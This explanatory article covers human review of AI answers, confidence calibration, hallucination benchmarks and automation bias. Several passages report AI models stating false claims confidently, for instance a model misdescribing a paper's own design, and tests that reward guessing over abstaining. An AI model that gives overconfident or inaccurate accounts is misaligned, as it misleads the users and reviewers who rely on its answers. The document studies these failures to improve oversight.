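# Human oversight of AI outputs: checking confident answers and knowing how far to trust them

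## What does it mean to check an AI answer?

Human oversight of AI outputs means having a person check an AI system's answer before it is acted on. Most of these systems are language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on text and generate text or code to answer questions and carry out tasks. People use them to look up the side effects of a medicine, summarise papers and write software. Many of their answers are right, but others are wrong, and some contain hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that the model presents as fact. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a model had made up.

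The reviewer of an AI answer is the person who decides whether to accept, correct or reject it. For some people this is a job, but more often the reviewer is whoever asked the question. An invented passage reads as fluently as the rest of the answer. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, compares the work to supervising a very fast, polished intern whose good and bad work sound equally sure. People who write something themselves mostly know when they have finished, but a reviewer doesn't know whether there is an error, where it would be or what it would look like. The reviewer is also responsible for the result. Feigh traces that difficulty to 1985, when the engineer David Woods described automation that in practice makes the decisions while a human keeps the responsibility. A stated confidence would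 help only if it were well calibrated, so that answers given 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

Most people say they check AI answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American users in May 2025 and found that 39 never verified answers, 14 always did and the rest sometimes did. The most common methods were searching online for more information, reading the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other internet users had said. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), by contrast, 38% of participants said they always verify answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The two groups of respondents differed, but some of the gap may come from the word "verify", which can mean anything from opening the original document to rereading the answer and finding nothing strange.

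### Plausibility, verification and redoing

Checking covers at least three activities: reading an answer for plausibility, verifying it against independent evidence, and doing the task again.

Reading for plausibility uses only the answer and what the reader already knows. It is quick and can be useful. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use language models for their own work. One noticed that a model had merged two items of a list, and another felt that a summary did not sound like the paper's authors. Doubts like these led the researchers to go back to the source.

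But this depends on the reader's knowledge, and people often ask because they lack it. One of the 16 admitted to accepting information on an unfamiliar topic if it sounded plausible. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* adds that such a reader may not recognise a failure even after something has gone wrong. Providing references does not seem to change the habit much, judging by a small experiment in Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026). Twelve students judged the accuracy of answers, most of them with references, from nine systems of mid-2025. The students seldom hovered over or clicked the references. ChatGPT's drew the most attention, with hover and click rates of about 22% and 12%. Yet the students mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

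Output that looks finished may have a similar effect. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), an analysis of 9,830 conversations with Claude, found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when the model produced something like a document or an app. This is a correlation, and users may have tested the output outside the conversation.

Verification means finding out whether an answer is right by using independent evidence, such as the source document, a test run of the code or a court's records. A model's justification, the explanation or reasoning it shows in support of its answer, does not count on its own. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes the plausibility of an explanation from its faithfulness: a convincing explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and it may omit factors that biased the result. A justification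 is still useful when it gives the reviewer something to look up or a step to work through on paper.

Auditors apply much the same rule to companies. According to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2019), auditors can't establish that an internal review works just by asking management, and a signature on the review is little or no evidence by itself. Tate and Yang (2026), in *Like drinking from a firehose*, similarly criticize workplaces that add a human to an AI process in name only and do nothing more.

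People can easily overrate how independent their evidence is, because two sources may repeat the same error. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page, and recorded which web pages they opened. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. One wrong answer, for example, named a species of mosquito as the single man-eating animal that has killed the most people, when the right answer is a tigress. Of the participants, 82 consulted non-AI pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who opened more of these pages were not more accurate. Part of the reason may be that the experimenters had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so anyone who searched could easily find the same mistake again.

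Checking an answer with a second AI model raises the same worry. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), 9.8% of the Reddit posts on AI and legal problems describe asking several models the same question, in one case to make them "argue with each other". This can work, and in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted further AI sources scored higher. But people can also be persuaded when models agree on a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, wrong advice led teams to abandon a correct first answer in 1.7% of cases, and in more than 10% when two AIs agreed on the wrong answer.

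People can also make mistakes while checking an answer. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed one researcher who confirmed a quotation in the original paper and then accepted the next two without looking. Others searched a source for a phrase and found nothing because the model had reworded it.

Redoing a task means producing an answer without relying on the model's, then comparing the two. For example, a bookkeeper adds up the column again, and a lawyer reads the contract and lists its risks before opening the model's list. Redoing the task can reveal omissions, which tracing an answer's claims to their sources cannot do, because a missing risk leaves no claim to trace. People also remember what they produced far better than what they only read, according to a meta-analysis of 86 studies that Feigh cites, so the lawyer comes away knowing the contract. But redoing the task takes about as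 much work as having no AI. If the answers differ, someone still has to find out which is right, and if they agree, both may rest on the same bad source.

### Checking for use and checking for training

A nurse who checks an AI's answer about a dose wants to know whether to use it now, for this patient. Companies that build language models have people rate answers for another purpose, which is to train the models to produce more of what the raters approve. No one ever has to act on the answers being rated.

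Checking an answer before using it and rating answers to train a model call for different care. The nurse needs to know whether the answer is good enough, and can put it aside and ask a colleague. A rater choosing between two answers can pick the better one and still approve a wrong answer. A nurse's mistake affects one patient, whereas a mistake that many raters share goes into the training and can turn up in the model's answers to other people. Ibrahim and colleagues report that raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. That preference can lead a reviewer to accept a bad answer, and in training it can make confident-sounding answers more common.

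### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them are wrong. The error rate, the share of answers that are wrong before anyone reviews them, is 5%. A reviewer catches 30 of the 50, which is a catch rate of 60%. The reviewer also rejects 19 of the 950 right answers, a false alarm rate of 2%. Accepting the other 20 wrong answers is overreliance, while rejecting the 19 right ones is underreliance.

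What comes out at the end is 931 right answers and 20 wrong ones, 951 in all, of which 2.1% are wrong. Without the reviewer it would have been 5%. In general, with error rate e, catch rate c and false alarm rate f, the share of wrong answers among those accepted is

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

Now suppose the model improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, while the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only 30% of those errors. The false alarm rate stays the same.

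| Per 1,000 answers | Error rate 5%, catch rate 60% | Error rate 1%, catch rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers caught | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 7 |
| Right answers rejected | 19 | 20 |
| Answers accepted in all | 951 | 977 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 2.1% | 0.7% |

The reviewer now misses seven in ten wrong answers, up from four in ten, yet people who use the accepted answers encounter about a third as many errors as before. A low error rate among accepted answers therefore doesn't prove that the review is good. If an organisation reports a rate of 0.7%, that may be mostly because its model is accurate.

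The reviewer's rejections are also less often justified, with 3 of 23 correct in the second case compared with 30 of 49 in the first. Someone who accepted all 1,000 answers unread would now make 990 correct decisions, while the reviewer makes 973. The example assumes the drop in the catch rate, but such a drop is plausible given what psychologists call automation complacency (monitoring a system too little because it is usually right) and automation bias (following its advice over other evidence).

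In ordinary work nobody knows the catch rate, because a missed error leaves no record. Experimenters can measure it by planting errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers arranged for 30% of the answers to be wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three most relevant paragraphs, and one had another AI's explanation of whether the answer was correct. Overall accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81% respectively, but the groups accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers. Together these figures imply that they caught roughly 74%, 81% and 41% of the wrong answers and rejected roughly 9%, 16% and 2% of the correct ones. The group with the AI explanation missed most of the errors but rejected almost no correct answers, so its overall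 accuracy didn't show how few errors it caught.

Published figures for overreliance need the same care, since researchers define it differently. In the worked example, the reviewer overrelies on 20 of 50 wrong answers, or 40%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a person must first answer correctly and then switch to the AI's wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* uses a similarly strict measure for its 1.7% overreliance figure and for underreliance, where teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct help. We can learn little from either figure about a reviewer who had no opinion beforehand and just accepted the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and point out that people may have to rely on a system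 they do not much trust.

The 1,000-answer calculation also works only if each answer is simply right or wrong, and long answers seldom are. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a text that is fluent and factually accurate but has gaps in its logic, and a reader may adopt its argument while rejecting its recommendation. Someone has to decide whether to count documents, paragraphs or single claims in such material, and the rates will depend on that choice.

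More important, this count gives every error the same weight. A researcher in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues noticed that a model had written GPT-4 where the paper said GPT-4V, but left it because it didn't affect the task. A wrong dose would also count as one error. If the seven errors that get through in the second case do about three times as much damage on average as the earlier twenty, the total harm is unchanged, and if they do more than that, it is greater.

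False alarms, where someone rejects a correct answer, also do harm, though how much may differ from the harm of a missed error. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that for community health workers, accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That ranking holds as long as the fallback is decent. If the worker rejects a correct warning about a drug interaction that no colleague would have spotted, the false alarm hurts the patient.

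## Does a confident answer deserve more trust?

A reviewer who can't check every answer might use the model's confidence to decide which ones to check. Confidence can mean the assured tone of the text, a probability the model outputs when asked for one, or the probabilities it computes internally as it generates the text. These can differ widely for the same answer.

An answer's tone is the least informative sign of whether it is correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model helping to prepare the paper, presented accurate tables of results and three false claims about the paper's own design in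 an equally confident tone.

A user can get a stated probability just by asking the model how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The model generates that number as text, like the rest of the answer.

At each step, a language model assigns an internal probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can therefore serve as the model's confidence in option B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains why these probabilities start out fairly well calibrated. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the penalty is larger when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. If the model regularly gave its favoured answers too much probability, scaling them all down would reduce the penalty, and training usually removes such a simple error. Later training rewards other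 things, such as approval by raters, and can make calibration worse. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, reprinted in the paper, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before that later training and worse calibration after it.

Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities. These probabilities are also harder to interpret for long answers, because a model can word the same claim in many ways and the probability is split among them.

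### Calibration and ranking

To find out how good a set of confidence figures is, researchers compare the stated probability p of each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference over N answers:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Under the Brier score, where zero is perfect, exaggerating confidence worsens a model's expected score. If an answer is right with probability q and the model states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

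Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands of confidence, such as 80–89%, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |average confidence in band b − share right in band b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b. An ECE of 0.10 means the bands are off by ten percentage points on average. The result depends somewhat on where the researcher draws the bands.

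AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence figures, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the figures rank answers no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

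A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose one model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and 80% of its answers are right. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence scores don't help a reviewer find the errors. Suppose a second model is right half the time and assigns 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones. Its ECE is almost 0.49, but its AUROC is 1, and a reviewer who checked only the answers marked 98% would find every error.

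### Bad probabilities in a useful order

Real models can resemble the second case, though their ranking is much weaker. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes. Half had to be little known and half moderately well known, and the model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. Over the next three weeks, the same model family tried to settle all 100, using web search, computation and separate instances to review the work.

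The researchers excluded eight conjectures that already had solutions before the model gave its forecasts and five with faulty or unclear statements, including two that the model "solved" only because a condition was missing. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs that software has checked. Its average stated probability of success was 0.617, which implies about 54 successes, but its actual success rate was 0.103.

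| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every conjecture. But the AUROC was 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 conjectures would have done better choosing those than choosing at random. Assigning 10% to every conjecture would have given a far better Brier score, about 0.09, but would not have helped the mathematician choose.

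Nine successes are few for estimating a ranking, and some came in linked groups, each solved by a single argument. The design also favours overconfidence, because a model that selects problems by its own estimates will tend to select those it overrates. The estimates were also forecasts about work not yet done, whereas a reviewer usually has a finished answer. Still, Khaitan and colleagues say that many of the misses occurred because the model mistook a plausible first step for a whole proof, and that reason would apply to finished answers too. For example, the conjecture it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

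Models do much better on short questions with known answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and most of the probabilities it gave were either near 25% or above 80%.

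One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence about people in general. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the top two are tied to three decimal places. Several fairly accurate models fell below the guessing baseline, which is stronger evidence that accuracy and calibration differ.

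All 15 models now have successors, so the scores describe an earlier generation. Overconfidence persists, however. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 models were overconfident when estimating the probability that a text contained a hallucination. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, found that accuracy rose with confidence but was mostly lower than it, with an ECE of 0.318. Many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

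### Wrong answers at 98%

Wrong answers given with high confidence are the most troublesome for a reviewer. Sánchez counted these in a September 2026 audit. Models from six companies answered 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. The folder held only the documents with the answers in one condition, and many irrelevant ones as well in a second, harder condition. In the harder condition, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence of 80 or more, and only 15 were below 50.

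The 72% depends on the grading. The grading software rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%, which is still a lot of confident errors. No model declined to answer, but the answer form required an answer.

The models differed a good deal in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or above, averaging 98.5, and 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. Its answers at 90 or above averaged 94.5, and 95% were right, which is nearly perfect calibration. With the irrelevant documents added, the accuracy of Fable 5's most confident answers fell to 89%, but their average confidence fell by only one point.

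*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of changed conditions. The researchers gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 82–84% of them correctly and stated slightly lower confidence than that. The researchers then replaced the right option in each question with "insufficient information". Some of the models kept choosing one of the remaining wrong options with high confidence. So a doctor can't assume that confidence figures that were accurate on exam questions will be accurate for a patient whose diagnosis isn't among the candidates.

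### Confidence as readiness to answer

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and stated their confidence before learning that they would then choose between showing the answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". In four models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would show its answer than whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher when the models used a ten-step verbal scale.

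This gap could arise even if a model's stated confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict the withholding very well. Kumaran therefore statistically removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model showed or withheld an answer, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. In one model, Gemma 4, Kumaran could also change how often the model abstained by altering its internal activity along a direction tied to stated confidence.

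The preference for commitment over correctness also appeared in four reasoning models and on harder questions. None of the eight models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones. If it does, a user who asks "are you sure?" mainly learns that the model would give the answer anyway.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace much of this readiness to answer to the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better however small q is. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays will be right one time in 365, and over thousands of such questions it will outscore a model that answers "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues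 examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on these tests are in effect training them to guess.

OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

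The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers, of a size that the test states openly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. An answer that is right with probability q then earns on average

q − k(1 − q),

which is above zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the test has to set t = k/(1 + k). Multiplying out gives t + tk = k, so t = k(1 − t), and therefore

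k = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. A threshold of zero is the same as an ordinary test, in which wrong answers carry no penalty. Because the instructions state the threshold, the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back on a question about a drug.

An earlier attempt to train a model with penalties for wrong answers failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever confidence threshold the prompt contained. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a cause in the training method, which compares the scores of several answers to the same question and divides the differences by the spread of the scores. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels the size of the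 penalty, so losing 9 points has the same effect as losing 1.

He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties to keep the training stable. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a small Qwen3 model declined to answer rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

Models can also abstain too often. According to *CalibraRL*, a model that replies "I don't know" may answer the same question correctly on other attempts. The user then misses a correct answer, much as they would if a reviewer had rejected it.

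### Reading a hallucination rate

Some tests do penalise guessing. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched one in November 2025, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 point for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. By the formula above, answering is worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% sure. The best models at launch scored barely above zero, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones.

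In early December 2026 the top score was 67, although the company had in the meantime removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting with that score and an accuracy of 79%. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers were wrong. On the other 9% of questions the model gave a partial answer or none. The same 12% can turn into very different error figures:

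| Measure for Claude Fable 5.2 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 79 − 67 | 12% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions it did not get right (the "hallucination rate") | 12 / (100 − 79) | 57% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions it fully answered | 12 / (79 + 12) | 13% |

The last figure, 13%, is the most useful to someone reading an answer, because it is the chance that an answer the model gives is wrong. It applies to questions like those in the test, and everyday questions may be easier. When the model doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time instead of declining to answer. That figure is useful for deciding whether the absence of an "I don't know" means anything.

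The lowest hallucination rates on the board are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. None of these models has one of the three highest net scores, so each scored at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4% and a net score of at most 64, each Gemini model can have answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly, and must have left at least a third without a full answer. A model at that upper limit would be wrong on about 2% of the questions it answered, compared with 13% for Fable 5.2.

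But a low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee reliable answers. A model could get only 10% of questions right and still have a hallucination rate of 8%. It would answer 8% of the remaining questions wrongly and decline the rest. Those wrong answers make up 7.2% of all questions, but 42% of the answers it gives. A weak model can keep its hallucination rate low by rarely answering. OpenAI points out that abstaining can be easier for such a model. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to judge whether it is enough.

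Which model ranks best on the leaderboard also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 9 points instead of 1, which suits a user who wants answers only above 90% confidence, Fable 5.2's score would drop from 67 to −29. A model with 65% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4% would still score about 53. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, which might abstain more often if the instructions stated the larger penalty.

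### Ranking answers and skipping checks

A reviewer can use confidence to decide where to start if, in that kind of work, right answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. This can be true even when the probabilities themselves are far off, as with the conjectures. But the numbers must vary enough to separate the answers, and the two models in Sánchez's audit differed greatly in this. In the condition with irrelevant documents, Fable 5 gave 118 answers with a usable number. Of these, 37 were below 90, including 14 of the 23 wrong answers. A reviewer who checked only those 37, and made no mistakes, would catch about 60% of the errors with less than a third of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol put only five answers below 90, and four of them were wrong. The other 22 wrong answers were among the 118 at 90 or above, where the average confidence was 98, so the number was almost no help in finding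 them.

Judging by Kumaran's results, token probabilities, where available, are probably a better guide than stated confidence to whether a short answer is correct. Before relying on stated confidence, it helps to check how much the figures vary, since in one of Kumaran's tests Gemma 4 stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

Using confidence to skip checks is riskier. In the Fable 5 example, nine of the 81 answers at 90 or above were wrong, and with a cut-off of 90 no one would have checked them. One wrong answer in nine may be acceptable in a first list of documents to read, but not in a loan decision. The choice to skip checks should depend on the share of answers above the cut-off that are wrong, which neither the AUROC nor an average ECE gives.

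A reviewer can learn that share only by checking a sample of high-confidence answers from the same kind of work. If 60 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the reviewer can be about 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%. To be equally sure that it is below 1%, the reviewer needs about 300 answers without an error. The result holds only for the model and the material in the sample, since the irrelevant documents alone more than doubled the error rate among Fable 5's most confident answers.

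## Why do people accept answers they have not checked?

Few reviewers take such a sample. Most judge an answer by its wording and by how the model has done before, and many don't check at all. Psychologists studied the same behaviour in aircraft cockpits and control rooms decades before language models existed, under the names automation complacency and automation bias.

Complacency concerns how closely people monitor a machine, and bias concerns what they decide after it gives advice. Both can lead to errors of omission, in which the machine fails to flag a problem and the person doesn't notice it either, and errors of commission, in which the machine recommends something wrong and the person does it.

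A doctor makes an error of omission when an AI summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy and the doctor doesn't check the full record, which is open in another window. If the AI recommends a penicillin and the doctor prescribes it even though the record lists the allergy, that is an error of commission. Complacency can lead to either error, since a doctor who has stopped reading records will also miss the evidence against a bad recommendation.

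### From cockpits to chatbots

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator to monitor the machine and step in when it fails. Monitoring is exhausting, and operators who seldom do the job by hand get out of practice, even though the cases left to them are the hard ones.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested how an unreliable aid affects people's attention. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their plane passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times. Half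 the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Yet these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Their general belief that the aid made mistakes evidently did little to make them look at the gauges.

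| Correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it. They got about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The abstract emphasises that people without the aid did better, which is true of those 12 events.

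Experienced pilots make such errors too. In a simulator study in the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false alert that called for shutting down an engine. All of them shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would only reduce its power in such a case.

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and argued that complacency and bias overlap because both come from how people distribute their attention. Someone with several things to do takes attention away from whatever a machine seems to be handling well. They may not look at the other instruments, may look at one that contradicts the machine without taking it in, or may notice the contradiction and discount it. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not remove them.

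### Attention, trust and effort

Complacency appears mostly when people have other manual work to do at the same time, such as the joystick task in Skitka's experiment. Users of language models are often in this position, because they want the answer for a letter they are writing or a patient who is waiting, and checking competes with that work.

Trust also grows with a run of right answers. In experiments with automated monitoring systems, people missed more failures when a system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When people notice a failure, their trust drops and then recovers slowly. But when a user misses a language model's error, they remember it as another good answer, so their trust can rise above what the model's record supports. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people got no feedback on the questions, and whether the chatbot's first answer was right had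 no clear effect on their later agreement with it.

Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones, even for someone who is looking. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners search bags. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Part of this is what an ideal reviewer would do. Suppose the reviewer notices something odd in an answer, and that such oddities are L times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. With an error rate of e, the odds that this answer is wrong are

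L × e/(1 − e).

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the reviewer should reject the answer only when these odds are above 1, which happens when L is greater than (1 − e)/e. If half the answers are wrong, any L above 1 is enough. At an error rate of 5%, the oddity must be more than 19 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, and at 1%, more than 99 times. So a reviewer who only wants to minimize mistakes will let a larger share of errors through as the model improves. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% falls from 99 to about 5. A reviewer of medical answers should therefore act on much weaker doubts than a reviewer of film recommendations, even if the two models are equally accurate.

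People also tend to anchor on the first answer they see and interpret later evidence in light of it. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. They treat this as anchoring, but unreliable search results could also explain it, since people with low digital literacy were especially likely to find them.

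Checking also takes effort, and people have little reason to check an answer that seems complete. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice. Source citations tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. One participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) said they had not verified an answer because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The wildlife experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which readers of an AI explanation missed most of the errors, found preliminary evidence that this problem was worse for complex answers, which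 also take the most work to check.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* (Orland) reports that people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The puzzles also fool many people working without AI, so some of those who accepted the faulty reasoning would probably have been wrong anyway.

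### When not looking is reasonable

A missed error doesn't prove that someone was complacent. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that even someone who checked each instrument exactly as often as they should would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurred. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that people looked less often than they should have, but most experiments record only the misses.

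Skitka's figures allow a rough estimate of when it pays to depend on an aid. With the aid, students gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and lost about 0.52 for each event where it failed. If x is the share of events where the aid fails, the gain outweighs the loss as long as

0.13(1 − x) > 0.52x,

which holds when x is below about 20%. The aid failed on 12%, so the students were better off with it, careless or not. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reached a similar figure in a 2007 review, in which aids stopped being useful at a reliability of about 70%. Both numbers assume that people keep behaving in the same way as the aid gets worse. They also count every error equally, and one missed engine fire could outweigh any number of gauge readings.

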